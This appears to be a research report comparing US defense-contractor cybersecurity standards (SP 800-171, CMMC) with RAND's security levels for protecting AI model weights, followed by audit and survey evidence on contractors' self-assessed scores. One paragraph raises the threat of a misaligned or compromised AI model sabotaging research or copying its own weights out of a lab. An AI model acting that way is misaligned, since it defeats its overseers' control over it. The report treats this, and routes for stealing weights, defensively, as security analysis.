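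The 2021 edition also has no enhanced requirements for physical protection, even though its definition of an advanced persistent threat includes physical attacks. It has none for storage media, maintenance or audit logs either. Level 3 has the same gaps, so a company holding plans for the bomber would need only the same locks, visitor escorts and access records as any other contractor with CUI.

The enhanced requirements probably make theft slower and more expensive, and they should improve a company's chances of noticing it. This follows from how they work. For example, an intruder whose software disappears every week has to break in again, and each attempt is another chance to catch him. How much the requirements help against a determined government is much less certain. Level 3 might eventually have provided some evidence, because Pentagon staff would have assessed a group of companies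 against the same 134 requirements. But the Pentagon suspended the rollout before Level 3 became a regular part of its contracts.

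## How much protection would these requirements give to model weights?

Full compliance with SP 800-171 would probably protect a lab's weights against most opportunistic hackers, but not against a well-organized criminal group, a dishonest employee or a foreign intelligence service. The 24 extra requirements of CMMC Level 3 would make theft harder to carry out and easier to notice, but would still leave several ways to steal the weights. On the five-level scale that RAND published in 2024, SP 800-171 alone roughly matches Security Level 2 (SL2), and CMMC Level 3 falls somewhat short of SL3. The CMMC and RAND levels are unrelated.

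### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND defined five grades of attacker, which differ in money, expertise, staff and existing access. Each security level describes a system that should stop attackers of the matching grade, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logs of who opened the weights |
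| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A limit, built into the hardware, on how much data can leave |
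| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND wrote that systems at its first four security levels can "likely thwart" the attackers each level is meant to stop, but that a system at the fifth level (SL5) could only "plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that no organization could yet achieve SL5.

To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier labs, about how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each type of attack against an average technology company. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5, then placed each defense in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it protects against. Eight of the 38 types of attack were probably feasible only for the two state-level grades, so a lab that plans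 only for criminals could overlook them.

The scale therefore rests on informed judgment and is less reliable toward the top. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3's measures would stop every attacker to thinking that no defense could seriously hinder the top grade of attacker. RAND also presents the measures as a way to calibrate a lab's security, not as a standard to meet item by item.

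RAND's SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, or equivalent ones, and those in CMMC Level 3, which the Pentagon had not finished defining in 2024. These two standards are only two of the roughly 40 measures that SL3 adds to SL2, so meeting them is not enough to reach SL3. RAND expected CMMC Level 3 to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors", although the Pentagon designed it to protect information that foreign governments want. SL4 includes controls that match FedRAMP High, one level above the FedRAMP Moderate standard that clause 7012 uses, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence.

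### Work on the scale since 2024

Most of the later work concerns SL5, the top of the scale. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its participants include lab decision-makers, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft written for the task force, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

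Thiergart and colleagues would keep weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems inside a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave stays in one building. A physical limit on its outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights inside even if other defenses fail, and staff would move anything too large for that limit on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this design may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also propose five tiers of staff vetting, but leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

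Thiergart and colleagues built this draft on SP 800-53, the NIST catalog behind SP 800-171, but they plan to map it to Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud security level for information classified up to Secret. So to protect weights from states, they started with the rules for classified data rather than those for CUI, and then added further requirements.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* extends RAND's earlier work with a design for SL5 data centers that run finished models. The design requires limited connectivity and fixed software. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to the research ideas behind a model and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A researcher can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation, so rules about storing files protect the ideas even less than they protect weights.

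Less of the new work deals with the step from SL3 to SL4, where the CUI rules would most need additional measures. One exception is *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which describes a scheme for checking a model's output. The scheme aims to increase the time a thief would need to secretly remove the weights, from minutes or hours to days or years.

### What the labs say they meet

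Labs publish little about their security, and their commitments vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 companies' policies cover weight security.

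Anthropic has been the most specific about which attackers it expects to stop. Its safety policy set out increasingly strict sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic applied the third, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures that include limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions. ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. These attackers are close to RAND's third grade.

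The standard doesn't cover every insider. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working for a state, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in 2026. According to Zvi's commentary on the new version, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections still apply and security must now cover insider threats. The new version also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4.

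Outsiders can't easily check such claims. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the "corporate espionage teams" Anthropic promised to guard against would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That promise is hard to keep because those companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, and their staff can enter the data centers.

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale directly, recommending levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, according to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks labs' safety practices. However, according to a footnote in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company means RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. Google DeepMind could therefore say it was aligned with SL2 without carrying out everything on RAND's SL2 list. The company recommends SL4 for a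 model that reaches its first threshold for automating AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt that level. AI Lab Watch thought the security measures in OpenAI's framework sounded like "SL2 or slightly better".

Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier labs at roughly SL3 overall. That may be too high, because Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers at some labs still kept weights on their laptops, which would fall short even of SL2. Attack Surface AI also describes a reported incident in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Access to a model doesn't necessarily include access to its weights, but SL3 requires any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself.

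According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, though RAND had counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the labs' defenses work, because skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years.

### The NIST requirements against RAND's measures

Apparently no one has published a line-by-line comparison of the NIST standards with RAND's measures, so the ratings below are based on the author's own reading of the texts. "SP 800-172" here means SP 800-171 plus all 35 requirements of the 2021 supplement, which is more than CMMC Level 3 requires.

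| Area | What RAND's scale asks for | SP 800-171 | SP 800-172 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to weights | A small number of people, working through software that prevents copying (SL3) | Partly covered: least privilege | Partly covered: adds dual authorization |
| Encryption in storage and transit | Strong encryption and managed keys (SL2) | Covered | Covered |
| Encryption in use | Chips that keep weights protected while they compute (SL4) | Absent | Absent |
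| Insiders | Repeated screening and an insider-threat program (SL3) | Partly covered: one-time screening and training | Partly covered: adds stricter screening and a response to adverse information |
| Monitoring | Constant checks for unusual use of the weights, and decoys (SL3) | Partly covered: logs and general monitoring | Covered |
| Limits on outgoing data | A cap on the total amount that leaves (SL3 and SL4) | Absent: controls where data goes, not how much | Absent |
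| Physical security | Two locked doors or checkpoints, and regular sweeps for intruders and devices (SL3) | Partly covered: locks, escorts and access logs | Partly covered: adds nothing |
| Suppliers | Security equal to the lab's own (SL3) | Absent | Partly covered: adds risk assessment and planning |
| Copying through the public service | Limits on use, and detection of suspicious queries (SL3) | Absent | Absent |

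CMMC Level 3 would give somewhat less protection than the last column shows, because the Pentagon left out some of these requirements. Monitoring, for example, would drop to "partly covered", although the lab would still have a security operations center and people hunting for intruders.

Requirements counted as "covered" can also differ in strictness. At SL3, for example, a lab must install critical updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on the systems that serve customers, while SP 800-171 doesn't specify a number of days. RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. Neither NIST standard specifies a team size.

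### Why weights are harder to protect than documents

The CUI rules were written mostly with documents in mind, such as technical drawings. A few people need a given drawing, and they need to read all of it. Model weights are very large, and many servers use them constantly, but hardly anyone needs to read them.

Model weights are large enough that a limit on outgoing data can slow their theft. The same limit would not protect the bracket drawing, which fits in an email. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected installation each year to about 5 percent of the size of the weights, and enforcing the limit with hardware such as low-capacity cables. For a terabyte of weights, that comes to 50 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need 20 years to remove the whole file. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, which would take two years to remove,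 because a compressed or partial copy may still be useful.

The limit is only useful if it caps the combined output of all accounts. RAND suggests that a lab might allow each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If every account used its full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave the lab in a year, far more than the 1 percent that RAND gives as an example of a total limit at SL3.

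The same limit is much harder to apply to a model that serves the public. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 characters of plain text a second, or roughly 260 words, shared among all the customers one installation serves. A popular chatbot would need many separate installations, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

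Constant use also makes encryption less effective. A company can keep a drawing encrypted until an engineer opens it, but a lab has to decrypt the weights in its chips' memory to answer any question, so on a busy service they are almost never fully encrypted. SP 800-171 protects the stored file and the connection between sites, but someone who controls the server may be able to read the weights from memory.

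RAND proposes confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in 2024 RAND thought it wasn't ready for everyday use. Two years later there were still gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor in the host computer, and that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still treats hardware protection for weights as an unsolved problem.

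Staff access also needs a different rule. Under least privilege, an engineer who is allowed to open a drawing can also copy it. At SL3, nobody can read the weights directly, except on an isolated computer in a room where no storage device can enter or leave. RAND suggests that at most 50 people should have that access and only 20 should be able to make copies. Other staff would send questions or training instructions through software that the security team had checked.

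This would change how researchers work, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights. RAND's experts also disagreed about whether a lab must limit access to the low tens of people. Some insisted on it, and others called it unnecessary or unrealistic.

The AI models themselves may also become insiders, a possibility SP 800-171 was not designed for. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could try to sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the lab. They expect defenses against foreign states to help, but their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat.

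Finally, an outsider can copy some of a model's abilities without accessing the stored weights. Distillation, which trains a new model on another's answers, requires only an account with the public service. The resulting imitation may be much weaker than the original but can still have valuable abilities. The CUI rules don't address distillation, because they aim to keep information from unauthorized people, and a lab sends its answers to customers deliberately.

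To counter distillation, RAND suggests limiting how fast one customer can use the model, looking for unusual patterns across many accounts, and blocking suspicious queries. It considers AI-specific defenses like these less reliable than ordinary security measures. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers defenses against distillation as well as weight security, according to the security blog rud.is (2026).

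### The level that full compliance would reach

Any estimate has to assume that the lab treats its weights as CUI on every system that holds them, including the servers that run the model for customers, and doesn't just protect one copy in an enclave.

On that assumption, SP 800-171 provides about SL2 protection. It includes most of what RAND asks for at SL1 and much of what it adds at SL2, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption, logs, training and visitor controls. But it wouldn't require the lab to take several other SL2 measures, such as tracking every copy of the weights on its network, having outsiders test its defenses before treating the system as secure, or keeping a response team on call around the clock. The lab could also use login codes from a phone app, while RAND wants physical security keys for access to weights because slightly more advanced attacks can get past the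 common forms of multi-factor authentication.

CMMC Level 3 falls between RAND's SL2 and SL3. It requires penetration tests, threat hunting and a security operations center, which RAND either asks for at SL3 or would recognize as serving the same goals. But SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as outside criminals, and Level 3 has no rule to keep authorized staff from copying the weights and no limit on outgoing data. Level 3 also lacks most of what a lab would need at SL4, where states become the main concern.

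If Attack Surface AI is right that the leading labs are already near SL3, imposing these requirements would not make their weights much safer. The requirements would mainly help by improving security at companies that have made no public commitments and by giving outsiders a written list to check the others against.

These estimates may be too low. RAND put both defense standards at SL3, and some of its experts thought that SL3's measures would stop any attacker. NIST wrote SP 800-172 specifically to defend against state-backed hackers, who are far more capable than the attackers SL2 is meant to stop. A lab that took clause 7012's duty of "adequate security" seriously would also have to go beyond the listed requirements. And since a terabyte is hard to move unnoticed, a good security operations center might catch a theft of weights even if it would miss the theft of a drawing. SL3 is therefore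 plausible for a lab that meets Level 3 and adds its own limits on access and outgoing data, though much of the protection would then come from those added limits.

The argument that the estimates are too high is stronger. RAND points out that different kinds of attack are independent routes to the weights, so strengthening one defense doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent encryption and a round-the-clock monitoring team can still lose its weights to a trusted employee, a careless contractor or someone with physical access to a server. Judged by its weakest defense, a lab that complied fully with SP 800-171 might be below SL2, and CMMC Level 3 would not close all of the gaps.

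Attackers have also improved since 2024. RAND scored what each grade of attacker could do at that time, and warned that some attacks could become much more feasible. In its proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, the think tank IFP warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If a small criminal group can now do what once took a professional team, a lab needs stronger defenses to stay at the same level. The NIST requirements that CMMC uses date from 2020 and 2021, so the protection they offer has probably declined since RAND drew up its scale.

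## Did contractors' self-assessments match their actual security?

Many contractors lacked security measures that their contracts required. Auditors found deficiencies at all nine companies whose networks they tested for a 2019 audit, and in a 2025 survey the median self-reported score was 60 out of 110. The number of companies that claimed more than they had done is harder to estimate, because the Pentagon seldom checked and nobody appears to have published results from re-checking a random sample of scores.

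### Signing without a score

Defense contractors have had to implement SP 800-171 since 31 December 2017, according to Darren King's *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC*. King directed DIBCAC, the Pentagon's team of assessors, which is part of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA). For almost three years after that date, most contractors had no score to post. They signed contracts containing clause 7012 and could mostly "self-attest" by writing a system security plan, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*.

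A company could honestly accept the clause with many of the 110 requirements unmet, because the company had to either implement them or develop a plan to implement them.

Many companies also didn't know what they had agreed to. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* cites a survey by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, in which fewer than 60 percent of respondents had read the clause, and half of those found it hard to understand. About 45 percent had not read SP 800-171. The article also reports that a consultancy assessed contractors that knew about the rules and wanted to meet them. None met every requirement, and on average they had implemented 39 percent. Companies that hire a consultant may have more gaps than most, though companies that have never read the standard probably have even more.

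The Pentagon began requiring bidders to post a score on 30 November 2020, according to the vendor SSE.

### The inspector general's audits

The most detailed evidence from before contractors reported self-assessment scores is the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), which the Secretary of Defense requested. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with Pentagon contracts worth $1 million or more, then dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, they held no CUI, or they kept it on government systems. Adding one company from an earlier audit made ten, but one of those used government equipment, which left nine whose own networks the auditors could test.

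When the audit began, none of the nine companies enforced multi-factor authentication for all their users, and two started doing so during it. Only one of the nine scanned its networks for known flaws and fixed them on time. Two did not scan, and six scanned but did not fix what they found within the time set by their own policies or routines.

Later audits found similar problems. The DoD Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarizes five audits from 2018 to 2023, including the 2019 one, that together assessed 29 contractors. It also covers five contractors that the Justice Department was investigating for possible fraud. For each weakness, the table below gives the number of companies, audits and fraud investigations in which it was found, in that order.

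| Weakness | 2019 audit (of 9 companies) | All audits (of 5) | Fraud investigations (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known flaws not found or not fixed in time | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| No multi-factor authentication or strong passwords | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| CUI unprotected on removable media, such as USB drives | 6 | 4 | Not listed |
| No reports or reviews of system activity | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Weak physical security | 2 | 3 | 4 |

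Contractors gave the 2019 auditors different reasons for lacking multi-factor authentication. One small company called it a financial hardship and believed that small businesses didn't normally use it. Another thought its physical security made it unnecessary. A third said that staff had to set up each of its 200 workstations by hand, although the inspector general had noted the same weakness there in May 2017. A fourth was also out of compliance, but it had recorded the gap in its plan of action and had configured 95 percent of its workstations by February 2019.

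The unfixed flaws were a danger, not just missing paperwork. One company's scan in July 2018 found 638 flaws, and 432 remained in September, including 37 rated critical and 333 rated high. One of the high-rated flaws had been publicly known since December 2015. The company told the auditors that keeping a full list of unfixed flaws would take too much effort, and another said it had too many to track.

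Other findings are weaker evidence. The auditors criticized seven companies for short passwords, but SP 800-171 sets no minimum length, and the Pentagon's 15-character rule applies only to its own systems. DCMA's director objected that the auditors were demanding more than the standard required. The auditors also wanted contractors to adopt the Pentagon's rule of locking accounts after 15 minutes of inactivity or three failed logins, though they accepted that one contractor's limits of 20 minutes and five failures met SP 800-171.

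The audit was at least as critical of the Pentagon. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract, and they did not always know which contracts involved CUI. In May 2018 the Pentagon gave DCSA, which supervises contractors with classified work, the job of overseeing CUI as well, but DCSA had not started by February 2019.

Of the 116 recommendations from the five audits, 24 were still open in October 2023. Seven of those came from the 2019 audit and concerned Pentagon policy. They included keeping an accurate record of which contractors hold CUI and assessing companies before contract award, both of which Pentagon officials had agreed to in 2019. The 2019 audit's recommendations about individual companies' weaknesses had all been closed, which suggests that contractors can fix specific faults when officials follow up. But three recommendations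 from a 2022 audit of academic and research contractors were still open after 19 months. Under these, contracting officers were to verify that particular contractors had fixed weaknesses such as unprotected CUI on removable media.

The auditors chose the controls they considered most critical and did not cover all 14 families of requirements, so their results can't be turned into scores. They also did not draw a statistical sample. The nine contractors from the original selection together held 3,374 contracts, so they were unlike a machine shop with one or two. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because a large contractor has more money for security but also more computers to protect.

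### The Pentagon's re-checks

DIBCAC began assessing large contractors in July 2019, while the Pentagon was still building the means to do so. In a presentation, DCMA (2020) listed one of its tasks as establishing the tools, databases and processes that would apply to everyone. The Pentagon adopted a method that assigned only "low" confidence to a contractor's own score and higher confidence to the government's medium and high assessments.

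According to SSE, an official told contractors that DIBCAC would review companies with a range of self-assessed scores, which is better than reviewing only those with suspiciously high ones. But he described the review as making sure that a company was "likely complying based on what you are saying". Such a review can catch a plan that contradicts the score, but not a well-written plan that the company hasn't carried out.

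Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, rank the ten requirements that DIBCAC most often found unmet:

1. Government-validated encryption
2. Multi-factor authentication
3. Finding, reporting and correcting flaws
4. Periodic risk assessment
5. Scanning for vulnerabilities
6. Reviewing and updating the list of events to log
7. Alerts when logging fails
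8. Reviewing and analyzing the logs
9. Testing the incident response plan
10. Keeping a baseline configuration, a record of how each system should be set up

Some of these failures may be less serious than they look. A company can fail a requirement because its working encryption lacks a government certificate, or because it has never tested its incident response plan, even if it responds well to incidents. Gaps in authentication, fixing flaws, scanning for vulnerabilities or reviewing logs are more serious because they directly help an intruder get in or stay hidden. The inspector general's auditors found these same four problems at companies they had chosen in another way, so how the companies were selected probably doesn't fully explain them.

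Under the Pentagon's scoring method, a company that missed only the ten requirements on this list could lose 36 points. Its score of 74 would be too low for even conditional CMMC status.

### GAO's reviews

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has mostly examined the Pentagon's programs, not contractors' networks. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) lists earlier GAO reviews of the Pentagon's efforts to protect the industry (2012), its outreach to small businesses (2015) and the first CMMC rollout (2021). The 2026 review found that the CMMC plans covered six of seven elements of a good strategy and only partly addressed the seventh, outside factors that could disrupt the program, such as a shortage of private assessors.

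GAO also reports that the Pentagon started CMMC, which covers about 200,000 companies, in response to the 2019 audit's findings from nine networks. The audit showed that letting contractors certify themselves could fail badly, which was reason enough to start checking, but it couldn't show how often self-certification failed.

The Pentagon's own staff were poorly prepared to notice inaccurate claims from contractors. By September 2025, 267 employees had completed an introductory online course on CMMC. The program office thought it would help if about 113,000 people, 70 percent of the intended staff, took the course within a year of the program's start.

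GAO found that the Pentagon's own systems for CUI met only 78 percent of the 110 requirements, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Itself Not Meeting CMMC Standards*. Even a large organization that helped to set the rules fell short of them, so a contractor's shortfall doesn't by itself suggest bad faith. The government inspects contractors that hold classified information, and it still finds violations. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews of these contractors in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 violations.

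Checking was far less extensive for CUI. The inspector general's five audits covered 29 contractors in about five years, while a Pentagon official said about 80,000 companies held CUI, according to README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*.

### What contractors report about themselves

Merrill Research conducts the longest-running survey of contractors. CyberSheath pays for the survey and sells compliance services to defense contractors, so it gains when they worry about their security. The figures are still useful for comparing years if the method stayed about the same.

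| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | -25 | -12 | 33 | 51 |
| Highly confident that the score is accurate | Not available | 94% | 89% | 65% |
| Use multi-factor authentication | 21% | Not available | Not available | 63% |
| Have vulnerability management | 20% | Not available | Not available | 44% |

The scores and confidence figures come from Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and the 2022 figures for security measures come from IT Brew's *Virtually no defense contractors are meeting the DoD's cybersecurity standards* (2022). The 2026 survey covered 302 contractors with annual revenue between $500,000 and $1 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the results may not describe the large companies that DIBCAC checked first.

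Contractors' scores varied widely. In 2022 the average was -25 but the median was 20, so some companies had extremely low scores. CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready* (2025) reports that the median had reached 60 by 2025, while 17 percent of contractors still reported a score below zero. These companies disclosed their low scores in the survey, but they may not have posted the same numbers in the Pentagon's database, and only 42 percent said they had posted a score at all.

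In 2025, 69 percent of surveyed contractors said they complied with the Pentagon's clauses, yet half of the reported scores were 60 or lower. Some contractors may have overstated their compliance. Others may have counted a plan to meet the requirements as compliance, which the rules allow, according to the inspector general's description.

Another 30 percent said they had completed a medium or high assessment, which only government staff can carry out. If the same share held across 80,000 companies, the government would have done about 24,000 assessments, which is implausible for one assessment center. Either the sample was unusual or many respondents misunderstood the question. Contractors that are confused about who assessed them may also be confused about their scores.

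Contractors' confidence has fallen since 2024 while their scores have risen. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) presents the higher scores as good news and the lower confidence as bad, but confidence may also have fallen because companies learned how much evidence they need. A contractor that scores itself at -12 can be quite sure of its score because it knows it has done little, while one that claims 90 has many more judgments to defend.

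Scores may also have risen because contractors were under pressure to reach a threshold. Before CMMC, a bidder needed a recent score but not a high one, so it had little to gain by inflating it. Since November 2025, contracts that call for a Level 2 self-assessment have required at least 88 points for conditional status, which gives a company at 75 a reason to interpret the requirements generously. The survey can't distinguish generous scoring from real improvement, although the growth in multi-factor authentication suggests that some of the improvement is real. Most contractors still reported being well short in 2026.

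Contractors that hired outside assessors provide a more direct test. In the 2026 survey, 63 percent of them said they had passed on the first attempt, and MeriTalk reports that 97 percent had used an outside firm to prepare. These companies were assessed before the Pentagon generally required it, so they were probably better prepared than most. More than a third still failed the first time, though they presumably expected to pass.

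*273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, a survey by a second vendor, Kiteworks, found that 96 percent of contractors were confident that their score would survive scrutiny. Kiteworks, which sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data, says that only 29 percent had both a current score on file and a FedRAMP-authorized platform to support it. But the Pentagon's clause requires FedRAMP-equivalent security only from contractors that keep protected information with an outside cloud company, so a contractor that stores that information on its own server could fail Kiteworks' test and still have an accurate score.

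### Thefts from contractors

In 2016 hackers stole sensitive data about the F-35 fighter from an Australian subcontractor. This and similar cases led the Pentagon to issue its new rules, according to PubKGroup's *Small contractors struggle to meet cybersecurity standards, Pentagon finds*. The theft shows why the Pentagon could not look only at its largest suppliers. But it came before the 2017 deadline for meeting SP 800-171, so it isn't evidence that a contractor broke a promise to comply.

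Whether full compliance would have prevented the theft depends on how the hackers got in. If they guessed a password or used a known software flaw, multi-factor authentication or prompt patching might well have stopped them. If they used an unknown flaw, SP 800-171 would have helped mainly by limiting where they could go next and logging what they did. The same Pentagon study that found small companies struggling also found that large contractors tend to send subcontractors more data than they need. Sending less would have reduced the loss however the hackers got in, but a subcontractor's self-assessment would not have revealed that it was receiving too much.

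The DoD Inspector General counted 248 security incidents that 126 contractors reported between March 2015 and June 2018. They included stolen laptops, accidental disclosures, and hackers copying data. In 84 of them, the contractor couldn't tell whether private personal information was involved, which suggests some companies didn't know what was on the affected systems.

In July 2018 the Pentagon's chief information officer said that basic precautions could prevent the overwhelming majority of incidents. That is plausible for incidents overall, since encryption makes most stolen laptops harmless. It is much less certain for the few thefts that matter most, because a state that badly wants a weapon's design will keep trying after the easy methods fail.

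### Error, optimism and fraud

The auditors documented non-compliance, which is different from a false claim of compliance. None of the audits set out to test whether companies had lied, and in 2019 most contractors had posted no scores for the auditors to compare with their networks.

Honest error must explain a good part of the gap. Many contractors had not read the standard, and the Pentagon often failed to tell them which information was CUI. A company that doesn't know where its CUI is can assess the wrong computers. The scoring also gives no credit for a nearly finished requirement, which a company can easily mistake for a finished one.

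Contractors probably also often overrate their security out of wishful thinking, though this is harder to prove. One contractor in the 2019 audit had a policy of fixing serious flaws within 48 hours, but left five open from August to December 2018. An assessor who read that company's policies would give it a better score than one who scanned its network. The Pentagon study of small contractors also found that larger ones were not doing as well as they thought.

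Some contractors do seem to have deliberately misreported their scores, but the evidence covers few companies. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 when its actual score was -142, according to Singh (2026), and Kiteworks notes that LOGZONE, which had claimed a perfect 110, settled a fraud case in June 2026. A settlement doesn't establish what managers knew when they posted the score. Singh, writing for a vendor, also says that self-assessed scores run about 100 points above what outside assessors find, but this figure doesn't appear to rest on a published comparison of scores. Justice Department cases are a poor basis for such an average, because investigators are drawn to the largest gaps.

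The Pentagon could answer much of this question by having DIBCAC check a few hundred companies on site, chosen at random from the score database, and publishing the difference between each company's own score and DIBCAC's. It would also need to record whether each company had misread a requirement, described unfinished work as done or had no basis for its claim. Only nine of the 26 contractors the inspector general selected turned out to be suitable for assessment, so a random sample would have to start with several times as many names as the number of companies to be checked. It would still miss companies that hold CUI but haven't posted a score.

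Even accurate scores would not show whether companies with higher scores lose less data. The Pentagon has both the scores and the contractors' incident reports, but it does not appear to have published a comparison of them. Such a comparison could be misleading, because a company that keeps no logs may miss incidents and therefore report none.

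## How does CMMC certification work?

Before it awards certain contracts, the Pentagon requires a company to have a "CMMC status", which records that its computer systems meet a fixed list of security requirements. Depending on the information involved, the company assesses itself, hires a private firm to assess it, or is assessed by Pentagon staff. Part 170 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the system. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended assessments by private firms and by its own staff, so contractors currently need only assess themselves. The Pentagon left Part 170 in place, however, and the Code still included it on 14 August, so the regulation still provides for all three kinds of assessment.

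### From five levels to three

According to *Defense Acquisitions* (Peters 2020), the Pentagon began work on CMMC in early 2019, partly in response to alleged thefts of large amounts of sensitive data from contractors. That December, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a framework for contractors' cybersecurity by 1 February 2020. An interim rule put the first version into effect on 30 November 2020, with a five-year phase-in.

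The first version of CMMC had five levels. Each combined security practices with "processes", which measured how far a company had made those practices routine. Every contractor, even one that held only federal contract information, would have needed an outside assessor. The interim rule drew about 750 public comments, according to the Pentagon's introduction to its final CMMC rule of October 2024, and the Pentagon began an internal review in March 2021. According to GAO's 2026 review, many of the concerns came from small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the industry and worried about paying for outside assessments.

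In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a three-level version of CMMC. It dropped the old second and fourth levels, which had been steps between the others, along with the processes and the practices it had added to NIST's list. Level 2 now has the same requirements as SP 800-171. The Pentagon also let companies assess themselves at Level 1 and, in some cases, at Level 2. Turning this plan into binding rules took four more years, so the first phase began about six years after the Pentagon first announced CMMC.

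### The three levels

Level 2 has two versions with the same 110 requirements. They differ in who does the assessment.

| | Level 1 | Level 2, self-assessed | Level 2, certified | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Federal contract information | Less sensitive CUI | Most defense-related CUI | CUI for the most critical programs |
| Requirements | 15 basic safeguards | 110 from SP 800-171 | The same 110 | The 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 |
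| Assessor | The company | The company | A C3PAO | DIBCAC, after a C3PAO has certified Level 2 |
| Frequency | Every year | Every three years | Every three years | Every three years, for both assessments |
| Requirements a company may leave unmet for up to 180 days | None | Some | Some | At most four of the 24 |
| Senior official's affirmation | Every year | Every year | Every year | Every year, for both levels |

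The program manager responsible for a purchase chooses the level. The regulation tells managers to consider how critical the military capability is, how likely someone is to steal the information, and how much harm the theft would cause, but it doesn't list which categories of CUI need an outside assessor. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2* (2025) explains that contractors need one if their CUI is in the CUI Registry's group of defense categories. Controlled Technical Information is in that group, so a machine shop with a drawing of an aircraft bracket would need certification. A contractor that held only personnel records might be able to assess itself.

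Senior acquisition officials can waive CMMC for a purchase "in very limited circumstances", but a waiver doesn't release the contractor from protecting the information.

Subcontractors that handle CUI under a contract requiring certification must be certified too. But if the main contract requires Level 3, they need only a Level 2 certificate, unless the Pentagon asks for more. This is a weak point because a foreign intelligence service can look for the main contractor's designs at a smaller supplier, as hackers did when they stole F-35 data from an Australian subcontractor.

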